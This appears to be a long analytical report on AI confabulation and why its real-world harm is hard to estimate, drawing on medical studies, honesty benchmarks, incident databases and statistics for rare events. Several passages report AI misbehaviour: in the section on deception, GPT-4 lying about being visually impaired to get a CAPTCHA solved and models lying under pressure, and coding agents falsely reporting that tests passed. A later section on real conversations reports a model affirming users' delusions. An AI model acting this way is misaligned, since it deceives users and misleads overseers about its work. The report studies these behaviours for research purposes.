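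A warning about the case at hand seems to work better than a general one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic-light colour based on assessments by three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The warning works only if the other models detect the error, and they may detect a planted error more easily than a natural one that all the models make.

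The radiologists who agreed with GPT-4's wrong diagnoses may not all have deferred to it. Some cases mislead both doctors and models, so a doctor can reach the same wrong diagnosis alone.

Other studies found less deference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) puts automation bias among pathologists at about 7 percent in its purest form. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of a model's responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the model caught most of them and made fewer errors overall with its help. The physicians in the NOHARM study ignored much of the good advice they received.

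Whether people form their own opinion before or after seeing the system's may explain some of these differences. The pathologists formed theirs first and were reluctant to give it up, even when the system was right. That suggests a doctor should settle on a diagnosis before reading the model's. But she should probably not tell the model her diagnosis, since Lopez and colleagues found that models tend to repeat a clinician's mistakes.

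### When a better system gets less scrutiny

The doctor in the earlier example, who relaxed as her summaries improved, had good reason to do so, because each check takes time and seldom finds anything. The share of all answers that contain an error and get past the reader is

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent, while the share of errors its users catch falls from 80 to 20 percent.

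| Error rate | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 2% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% |

If a new model cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 2 percent, but users go from catching 80 percent of errors to catching 20 percent, the rate of uncaught errors falls only from 2 percent to 1.6 percent. The new model is still safer per answer, and even if users stopped checking entirely, the uncaught rate would only return to 2 percent. A smaller improvement carries more risk. If the error rate only halves, to 5 percent, and users catch just 20 percent of errors, the uncaught rate doubles to 4 percent.

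People may also use a better model more. For example, a doctor might miss 20 errors in 1,000 answers from the old model but 32 in 2,000 answers from the new one, even though each new answer is less likely to mislead her.

It is less clear how much people cut back on checking in practice. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* describes a simulation based on data about people's reliance on AI. Raising the system's accuracy from 50 to 90 percent increased reliance by about 8 percentage points, far less than the drop in checking assumed above. Predicted errors fell from 35 to 8 percent for new staff on moderately complex tasks. However, the simulation can only reflect the relationship built into it, and a system that is right 90 percent of the time still makes enough errors to remind people regularly to check.

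*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a lower error rate for a model that reads images of lung tissue, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3 percent). Adopting the model's error did harm in only 12 readings, by the study's strict definition. This is encouraging, but the pathologists had the tissue image in front of them, while a doctor who reads a summary to avoid opening the record has nothing comparable to look at.

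### Error, indifference and strategic deception

Readers see the same false statement whatever caused it, but the cause matters to anyone trying to prevent another. In an honest error, the statement matches the information the model has, such as a wrong date that many web pages repeat. With indifference to truth, nothing in the model settles the question but it answers anyway, as when a model gave three birthdays for Adam Kalai. In strategic deception, the model gives an answer that contradicts its own internal evidence and serves some goal. In one early test, GPT-4 falsely claimed to be visually impaired so that a hired worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

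An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish these cases, because it only compares the answer with the truth. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also compared the answer with the model's belief. For each of 1,500 examples, they first gave the model a prompt that pressured it to state something false, such as a request to draft a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. They then asked about the same fact neutrally three times, with two extra questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agreed, they treated that answer as the model's belief.

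A model is accurate when its beliefs match the truth, and honest when what it says under pressure matches its beliefs. The US poverty rate, for example, was 11.4 percent in 2020, so a model that believed it was above 5 percent would be accurate on that point.

| Neutral answers: above 5%? | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Counted as a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
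| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inconsistent | No | No clear belief | No |

A model can therefore be honest but wrong, and it can count as lying even when its statement is true. The last row covers arbitrary confabulation. A model that gives a different birthday each time it is asked has no stable belief to contradict, so MASK does not count its answer as a lie.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. These models are nearly two years old, so their individual scores are mainly of historical interest. It matters more that models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60), because this means that a falling rate of factual errors is no evidence of honesty.

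Every example included pressure to lie, so the scores do not measure how often models lie in ordinary conversation. The benchmark also leaves out deception by omission. An automated judge decided what each answer meant, and the final result agreed with human labels 86.4 percent of the time. The most serious limitation is that the benchmark did not check whether the model intended to deceive. Ren and colleagues define lying as stating what one believes to be false so that someone will accept it, but they built that intent into the examples. A model that drafts a misleading press release because a user asked for one may only be following instructions.

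When a model reports on its own work, there is often better evidence than its answers to neutral questions. If a coding agent says that it ran a set of tests, the log of its actions shows whether it did. A test missing from the log proves the report false but doesn't explain why the model wrote it. The model may have written "all tests passed" because reports of finished work usually end that way, just as a scribe filled in an examination that never took place, or because training rewarded it for looking finished. If the log was in the text the model was working from, the false report contradicts evidence the model had. That makes an honest error less likely but does not by itself establish that the model had a goal.

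People can also use adversarial prompts to get false statements from a model that it would otherwise avoid.

### Is "deceive" the right word?

The case for calling confabulation "deception" starts with its effect on the person deceived. Jones and Bergen describe a model's ability to deceive people as the ability to give them a false belief, in their case that the model is a person. Deception in this sense requires no intent, just as a moth's markings can deceive a bird. The word also keeps attention on what the user came to believe, whereas "error" suggests a fault confined to the model.

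Some evidence also supports the stricter sense. Larger models answer related questions more consistently, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that it is reasonable to study models' beliefs. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 percent of cases. This shows that the model could give the right answer without the pressure, but not that it had meant to mislead anyone.

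The argument against calling confabulation "deception" is that deception, as most people understand it, requires an intention, and a random choice between dates involves none. Hicks and colleagues prefer "bullshit" partly for this reason. The word "deception" can also attribute the intention to the wrong party. Danry and colleagues call their AI system deceptive, but GPT-3 only completed sentences such as "This is TRUE because" about headlines that the researchers knew to be false. If anyone deceived the participants, it was the researchers, who told them so afterwards.

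NIST's loose use of "deceive" is reasonable as long as it describes only the effect on the user. Calling a false statement a lie requires more evidence, at least the kind of contradiction that MASK tests for and preferably some sign of a goal. When the chatbot told Wongbandue it was real, the effect on him was the same whether or not it intended anything. But intent matters a good deal for what Meta should change, because better calibration would not help if the false claim came from the character the company had designed.

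## Why is the downstream impact hard to estimate?

A false answer does no harm until somebody receives it, misses the error and acts on it, and even then the action may turn out well. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives an estimate of the harm:

expected harm = uses × chance of an error × chance that it goes unnoticed × chance that someone acts on it × severity − harm that would have occurred anyway

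Severity could mean money or years of life lost. The simplest measure is the chance that acting on the error leads to serious harm, which makes the final estimate a number of serious harms. "Acting" has to include doing nothing when the answer recommends it, as when a patient stays at home after false reassurance.

### A range of 30,000 to one

Suppose people ask chatbots 10 million health questions a day. The true number is probably higher, since OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care. The other figures in the table are illustrative guesses.

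| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions a day | 10 million | 10 million | 1 |
| The answer contains an error | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| The user doesn't notice it | 30% | 90% | 3 |
| The user acts on it | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Acting on it causes serious harm | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| **Serious harms a day** | **0.15** | **4,500** | **30,000** |

The low figures give about 50 serious harms a year, and the high figures give more than 1.6 million. None of the individual ranges looks absurd, but the combined estimate is too wide to tell whether confabulation is a minor nuisance or a public health disaster. Both totals also still include any harm that would have occurred anyway.

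The two ends of the range are unlikely, because the four guessed factors would have to all be at their lowest or all be at their highest. If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, and the factors are independent, about 90 percent of the results lie between 2 and 400 serious harms a day. That is still a 200-fold range, and the assumption of independence is doubtful.

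Even with better benchmarks, the estimate would remain very uncertain. If researchers knew the error rate exactly, the full range would shrink from 30,000-fold to 3,000-fold. If they knew the severity exactly instead, it would shrink to 300-fold.

### Who holds the data

No single organisation can observe the whole chain from a confabulation to its downstream impact. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), which NIST published in March as NIST AI 800-4, catalogues the monitoring problems that practitioners and researchers mention. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 people from companies, universities and federal agencies. It covers AI monitoring in general and doesn't measure how much each problem matters.

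Even the number of uses is hard to estimate, though it looks like the easiest factor. A developer can count the messages in its own chatbot, but other companies also build its models into their products, and the developer learns how those companies use the models only if they share that information. Some employees also ask work questions from personal accounts, which their employers can't see.

The impact of open-weight models is even harder to estimate. Anyone can download their parameters and run them privately, so no central organisation has a record of what people ask them. One workshop participant pointed out that nobody can retract these models either. If researchers found that an open-weight model gave a dangerous answer about a common drug, the developer could release a corrected version, but the old copies would keep working.

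Even a complete count of messages would not show who sent them. Workshop participants wanted to know whether a system's users were children, doctors or people caring for the elderly, because the danger of an error depends partly on who receives it. A nurse may recognise a wrong dose that a parent would give to a child. Collecting such details conflicts with privacy, and companies may be unable to share logs containing personal data without consent. It also isn't always clear from a conversation why someone asked.

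Benchmarks include the right answers needed to calculate an error rate, but real conversations don't. Rao and colleagues cite digital health research which found that the correct labels for cases in actual use are often late, expensive or unavailable. If a patient asks whether her headache is a migraine, the right answer may emerge only after a scan several weeks later, and the developer will probably never learn the result. Published error rates therefore come mostly from questions chosen because their answers were known.

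The share of errors that go unnoticed is harder to observe, because complaints and thumbs-down buttons record only errors that users caught. One workshop participant expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only the unhappy ones to answer. Experiments with planted errors can measure this share, but only for the people and tasks in the experiment. Rao and colleagues observe that workshop participants talked proportionally more about how people interact with AI than the papers did, which they think could mean researchers have neglected the subject.

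AI developers have the conversations but seldom learn about the last two steps, what users did and what happened to them. A hospital that treats a patient for an overdose seldom has the conversation. For example, the doctors of the man with bromide poisoning never saw his. Linking conversations to outcomes for many patients would require either their consent or a method that protects their privacy, as well as an organisation willing to do the work. Participants in the NIST workshops couldn't agree on which organisation that should be.

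The companies with the best data have reasons not to share it. Rao and colleagues list trade secrets, legal exposure and the lack of any incentive to report incidents. For example, if a company proved that its chatbot had injured 50 people, the research would be useful, but it would also give those people evidence for a lawsuit.

Workshop participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. Research on confabulation has some of this problem because a team can measure an error rate with a model and a set of questions, but to learn what people did with the answers, it has to recruit participants, follow up with them and often obtain medical records.

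### Why the averages can't simply be multiplied

Even if researchers overcame these obstacles and knew the average of every factor, multiplying the averages could still give the wrong estimate, because errors may be hardest to notice on the questions where they are most common. In this invented example, half the questions are easy and half are hard.

| Questions | Answers with an error | Errors that go unnoticed | Answers with an unnoticed error |
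|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Hard half | 19% | 80% | 15.2% |
| Product of the simple averages | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| True overall rate | 10% | 77% | 7.7% |

The simple averages suggest that 5 percent of answers contain an unnoticed error, but the true rate is 7.7 percent. The 50 percent figure gives easy and hard questions equal weight, although 95 percent of the errors are in answers to hard ones. Among actual errors, 77 percent go unnoticed, and 10 percent times 77 percent gives the right result. In general,

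average of (a × b) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

where the covariance is positive if a and b tend to be high together. Here it is 2.7 percentage points. If people instead missed 80 percent of the errors on easy questions and 20 percent on hard ones, both simple averages would stay the same but the true rate would be only 2.3 percent. Two perfectly accurate studies, one of error rates and one of how often people miss errors, are therefore compatible with any rate from 2.3 to 7.7 percent in this example.

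The higher figure is probably closer to reality, because specialised questions tend to be hard for both models and readers. The same problem affects the later steps. People may check more carefully before a dangerous action, which would lower the true harm, or they may act quickly because they are frightened, which would raise it.

The formula is exact only if researchers measure each factor among the cases that reached that step. They would need the share of real, unnoticed errors that people acted on, and the share of those actions that did serious harm. In practice, researchers have to take the error rate from a benchmark, the unnoticed share from an experiment on physicians, and the severity from a panel's opinion. Each figure describes a different group of people and a different set of errors.

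### Rare events and the rule of three

Serious harm is probably a rare result of asking a chatbot a question, and rare events take very large samples to measure. Suppose reviewers read n answers and find no severe error. If the true rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

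(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can claim only that the risk is probably no more than 3 percent, not that it is zero. The approximation works for more than about 30 cases.

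| Rate to rule out | Answers to review without finding a severe error | Severe errors a day at that rate, in 10 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 |

Reviewers have to read about 300,000 answers and find no severe errors to rule out a severe error rate of 1 in 100,000. If a clinician needs five minutes for each answer, that is 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. A model that is safer than required can still fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, there is only a 22 percent chance that 300,000 answers contain no severe error. The review also measures only errors, so to put the same limit on severe harm, reviewers would have to find out what happened to 300,000 users.

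Such low rates matter because so many people use chatbots. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a future in which more than a billion people may run AI agents continuously, and even failures with a probability of one in a billion could be frequent.

A test that finds no failures still provides some evidence, but less when the failure rates in question are lower. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for safety tests that try to provoke harmful answers. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model fails on 1 percent or 0.5 percent of prompts. If the model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, the chance that the higher rate is the true one falls from 50 to about 7 percent. If the choice is between 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result lowers that chance only to about 44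 percent. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but fall short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones. The same arithmetic applies to confabulation, provided that the test questions resemble what people actually ask.

Researchers have found ways to need fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives bad answers more often, then correct for the alteration:

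estimated rate = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here x is an answer from the altered model, h(x) is 1 if the answer is bad and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give to that answer. A bad answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce counts as a thousandth of a bad answer. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for hallucinations, though Angell and colleagues tested these on only 20 leading questions and two small open models. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid altering the model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They repeatedly shift sampling towards unfinished answers that seem to be leading to the rare event.

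These methods are promising for estimating the error rate but can't do much for the rest of the chain. The method from Angell's team requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT. It also estimates the rate for only one exact wording of a question, and the rate can vary greatly with wording. Phi-4, a small model, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19 percent chance for the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings. If confabulation is even a tenth as sensitive to wording, a precise rate for a test question would be a poor guide to the rate across the many ways patients might phrase it. Researchers also have no comparable shortcut for people, because they can't make a patient more likely to act on dangerous advice and then correct for it afterwards.

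### When many people use the same model

The rule of three assumes independent answers, but answers from one model aren't independent. If reviewers read 100 answers to each of 3,000 questions, and the model either always or never makes a severe error on a given question, they have 3,000 independent observations, not 300,000. If they find no severe errors, they can rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000.

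In a footnote on "algorithmic monocultures", NIST says that when many organisations rely on the same model for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, they become more vulnerable to failing in the same way at the same time. Elsewhere in the profile, it describes the large models that other products are built on as possible single points of failure.

Suppose 10,000 clinics each ask a chatbot the same question about a drug, and each has a 1 percent chance of getting a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, the number of clinics that get a wrong answer will average 100 and nearly always fall between 80 and 120. If all the clinics use one model that gives them the same answer, there is a 99 percent chance that none gets a wrong answer and a 1 percent chance that all 10,000 do. The average is still 100, but a researcher who examined 20 such questions under the shared model would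 have an 82 percent chance of seeing no errors, and might well conclude that the system was safe.

Real chatbots fall between these extremes because the random draw varies their answers. Using models from several companies makes the errors only somewhat more independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another. Among the 71, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Among the 349, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

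*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of these questions may have been in the models' training data, which could distort the figures. All three studies used test questions, so the correlation in everyday use may differ.

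A second chatbot is less useful as a check if it shares the first one's errors. Suppose a patient takes a multiple-choice question with three wrong options to a second chatbot that is wrong on 10 percent of questions. If its errors were independent and random, it would repeat the first chatbot's mistake about 3 percent of the time. But if it is also wrong on half of the questions the first one gets wrong (an invented figure), and picks the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, it repeats the mistake 30 percent of the time. The patient then has more reason to believe a false answer, because two chatbots gave it.

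Researchers who use one model to grade another have the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked some of their right answers as wrong. An automated judge can therefore produce an error rate that is too low or too high, depending on whether the judge is stronger or weaker than the model it grades.

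Choosing more varied models helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by checking how well each pair's answers compress together as computer files. Models whose texts had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers, though the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of difference, deciding by majority vote, gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. That gain is useful to someone designing a system, but most people who ask a chatbot about their health don't consult five models.

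### Slow harm and changing models

The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning could trace his illness to its cause. Other harms are too slow or too thinly spread to trace this way. Suppose chatbots give 100,000 people slightly wrong advice about their blood pressure tablets, and this raises their risk of a heart attack in the next year from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. The advice would cause about 100 of the group's 1,100 heart attacks, but neither the patients nor their doctors could tell which ones.

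An incident database would contain none of these cases, because nobody would have an incident to report. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who have had this problem with harms that are spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any individual. Only a very large comparison between groups would reveal the extra heart attacks. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow about 160,000 people who received the wrong advice and as many who didn't.

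NIST's profile also distinguishes risks that appear suddenly from those that build up over long periods, such as the effect of disinformation on trust in public institutions. Confabulation might similarly lead people, over time, to stop believing true answers or to stop learning how to check them. These effects are hard even to define, and the formula above omits them because it counts harm one answer at a time.

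Long studies are also difficult because the model rarely stays the same. Workshop participants complained about the pace of vendors' releases and asked how to detect when a model had become stale. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 answers a day and need 300 days to check 300,000. If the developer replaces the model every 100 days, they will have checked only 100,000 answers from each of three versions. For each version, they can rule out only rates of 3 in 100,000 or higher, unless they assume that the versions are equally safe. The developer may also have replaced the third version by the time they finish.

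The users also change. Rao and colleagues report that participants wanted to document how people's behaviour changes as they use these systems over time. If the number of serious harms halves after a new model is introduced during a study, the model may be better, users may have learnt what not to ask, or more cautious people may have started using it. Keeping a random half of the users on the old model would help separate these explanations, but only the developer can do that, and it would be hard to justify if the new model seemed clearly safer.

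### Compared with what?

The last term in the formula, the harm that would have occurred anyway, may be the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe it. NIST notes that any claim of harm presumes a baseline, but it does so in footnote 8 of its profile, which is about bias rather than confabulation. When a system works better for one group than for another, people may disagree about the right baseline, and so about whether the gap is a harm. NIST therefore gives examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without any AI system, so that the harm is unambiguous.

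That standard is also reasonable for confabulation, but "without any AI system" can mean several things. Suppose that 300 of a million people who ask a chatbot about chest pain come to serious harm. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| What they would have done otherwise | Serious harms | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Called a nurse | 100 | 200 more |
| Used a search engine | 280 | 20 more |
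| Asked nobody | 500 | 200 fewer |

The same chatbot is dangerous, roughly neutral or lifesaving, depending on what the user would otherwise turn to. Real users would include all three groups, in proportions that vary with the time of day, the country and the price of a doctor's appointment. The net effect is also a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the figures for the chatbot and the search engine could each be off by 20 percent, the chatbot might cause anywhere from 96 fewer to 136 more serious harms than the search engine.

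The right baseline also depends on the question. To measure the harm from confabulation, researchers should compare a wrong answer with the right answer the same chatbot might have given. To find out whether the chatbot does more harm than good, they should compare it with having no chatbot and also count the people its right answers helped. If a chatbot wrongly reassures a man who would have ignored his chest pain anyway, he is worse off than with a right answer but no worse off than without the chatbot. People who disagree about the dangers of medical chatbots may agree on the facts but be making different comparisons.

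The baseline for measuring impact is also changing. Search engines now show AI answers above their results, so a control group that uses only web search may still be reading a language model's output. As chatbots become a normal source of advice, researchers will find it harder to recruit a comparison group whose behaviour is unaffected by them.

### When rough bounds are enough

One can object that few decisions require a precise estimate. A decision-maker needs to know only whether the harm is large enough to change her choice, and even a 30,000-fold range may be narrow enough for that. A safeguard that halved the serious harms in the first example would prevent between 0.075 and 2,250 a day, or at least 27 a year. If it cost $1 million a year, preventing one serious harm would cost at most about $37,000, which is probably worth paying, so no further research would be necessary. If it cost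 $1 billion a year, preventing one would cost between about $1,200 and $37 million, and the decision would depend on information that nobody has.

Unknown factors also matter less in comparisons. If a hospital is choosing between two models for the same staff and task, the number of uses, the chance that someone acts on an error and the severity of the harm may be roughly the same for both. If so, the model with half as many unnoticed errors will do about half as much harm, whatever the total is. This is a good reason to publish error rates even when nobody can convert them into numbers of injuries. The comparison fails if staff check the better model's answers less carefully, or if its remaining errors are more dangerous.

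Kaur's analysis partly supports this view. It shows that a few hundred prompts can provide strong evidence about failures that happen around 1 percent of the time, so a company checking whether its chatbot often misstates the refund policy doesn't need 300,000 answers.

A bound is less useful when its two ends would lead to different decisions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an estimate that is too low can miss a real danger, while one that is too high can cause false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place. A government can't sensibly divide a limited budget among confabulation and the other eleven risks in NIST's profile if the figure for one of them may be wrong by a factor of 30,000.

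Rough bounds also do little to help a health service decide whether to recommend a chatbot to patients who can't get an appointment. The plausible effects range from preventing serious harm to causing it, and a more accurate count of the chatbot's errors would not be enough to decide. The health service would also have to find out what those patients do now and how often it goes wrong.

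## Which methods have produced estimates, and how far can they be trusted?

Nobody has measured every step from a confabulation to an injury, but several groups have estimated some of them. Journalists have multiplied an error rate by the number of searches, Anthropic has used its own models to analyze users' conversations, and researchers have run trials in clinics. The results range from tens of millions of wrong answers an hour to no detectable harm, mostly because they cover different steps.

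### Counting wrong answers in Google Search

The best-known estimate concerns AI Overviews, the answers that Google generates and shows above its search results. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) reprints a New York Times report on a test in which the start-up Oumi ran the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA as Google searches. The Overviews were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model behind them. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so the Times concluded that it gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

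The calculation is

wrong answers an hour = searches an hour × share that show an Overview × share of Overviews that are wrong

Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. The other two factors are less certain, and outlets that started from the same test published different totals. TechSpot reported more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) reported up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. The first two rows of the table show assumptions that reproduce these totals, and the third row is an invented example.

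| Searches that show an Overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 57 million |
| Half | 9% | 26 million |
| Half | 1% | 2.9 million |

The third row matters because nobody knows the error rate for ordinary searches. A Google spokesman objected that the test did not reflect what people search for and that SimpleQA contains mistakes. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but the first objection is sound, since many people use Google to find a shop's opening hours or a website they already know. The grader was also an AI system and could make mistakes.

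An exact count of wrong answers would still not measure harm. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death. Punwasi noticed that a newspaper headline directly below contradicted it. His wrong answer counts the same in the total as a wrong drug dose would. The calculation covers the first two factors in the harm formula, uses and errors, but not whether anyone believed the answer or acted on it. It also lacks a baseline. The Decoder points out that the test did not address whether people would have got better answers from ordinary search results.

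The test's one finding about whether people can catch errors was that the Overviews became harder to check even as they became more accurate. In October, 37 percent of the correct Overviews linked to pages that did not fully support them, and by February 56 percent did.

### Collecting reports of harm

Incident databases record harm that somebody has already blamed on an AI system. The AI Incident Database is public and built mostly from news reports. An automatic system sorted 988 of its incidents by type of risk and put 105 of them, about 11 percent, under "false or misleading information".

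This is only a rough guide to the share of incidents that involve confabulation. Some confabulations probably went into a larger category, "lack of capability or robustness", which has 253 incidents. If all 253 were confabulations, the share would be 36 percent, but the category presumably also includes other failures, such as robotaxis driving into floods.

The share depends heavily on what editors choose to look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. He grouped 19 of them as failures in legal, policy, press and other formal records, including invented references in a South African government white paper. The group also includes a failure that isn't confabulation, in which a system skipped graduates' names at a college ceremony. Atherton warns that his groups do not measure how often harms occur. For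 example, many of the 148 incidents are from Kosovo because he chose to search the local press there.

These 19 entries are also far fewer than the 435 court decisions in Charlotin's database from the second quarter of 2026 alone. An incident database evidently misses most cases, even when the confabulation is of a kind that leaves a public record.

Trends in incident reports are also hard to interpret. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reports of AI incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, but reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. Atherton told Booth that the overall rise partly reflects closer media attention. The fall in misinformation reports may likewise reflect only a decline in media interest in chatbot mistakes.

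The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger collection, which listed about 19,438 incidents and hazards in late November 2026. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies clusters of articles about AI, GPT-4o mini discards those that seem irrelevant, and GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The OECD acknowledges that the collection covers only a subset of what happens. It does not appear to publish the share that involves confabulation. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and health.

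The monitor includes some entries that aren't events in the usual sense, such as OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025). It describes a NewsGuard test in which the rate of false information from leading chatbots rose from 18 to 35 percent in a year. The monitor's explanation counts the spread of false information as harm to communities, so an error rate was recorded as a harm without anyone identifying a person who believed one of the answers. Anyone who used the monitor to check whether higher error rates lead to more harm would partly be comparing error rates with error rates.

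The severity of recorded incidents is also hard to judge. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated the severity of ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement was only "fair", at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure. The reports also often leave out details that a reviewer would need.

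### Having a model read real conversations

AI companies can examine the middle of the chain because they have the conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a person's picture of reality, value judgements or actions.

There were too many conversations for people to read, so language models classified them. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation none, mild, moderate or severe against written criteria. For reality distortion, "severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. When a conversation was rated moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had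 taken effect, such as a user describing something they did because of a false belief. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Opus classified 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Signs that a distortion had taken effect appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations. That figure includes moderate cases as well as severe ones, so it can't be used to work out what share of the severe cases took effect.

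These rates are less reliable than one might expect from such a large sample. Opus's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "mild" would count as agreement whether the human had chosen none, mild or moderate. False positives can also greatly affect the rates for rare categories. A rate of 0.076 percent amounts to about 1,140 conversations, and if Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false positives.

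The study probably also misses many ordinary confabulations. Sharma and colleagues report that distortion came less from invention than from Claude agreeing with what users already believed or being too precise about things nobody could know. In some conversations, it confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. Invention may seem less common partly because the method has no step for looking up facts. The model reading the conversations can detect flattery from the text alone, but it can detect a wrong drug dose only if it has learned the correct one.

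Researchers also can't see what happens after the conversation. Someone who follows bad advice and regrets it may never come back to say so, which is why Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound. Feedback buttons would not help much, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

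*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) counts errors instead. It found hallucinations in 251 of 800 question-answer pairs from real users' conversations with models, or 31.4 percent. Of these, 157 conflicted with the facts, 85 with what the user had supplied and 9 with the rest of the conversation. Questions about maths and about dates had the highest rates, at 60 percent each. The overall rate is about 400 times Anthropic's figure for severe distortion, but the two are compatible because a wrong sum counts as a hallucination and would distort few people's view of reality.

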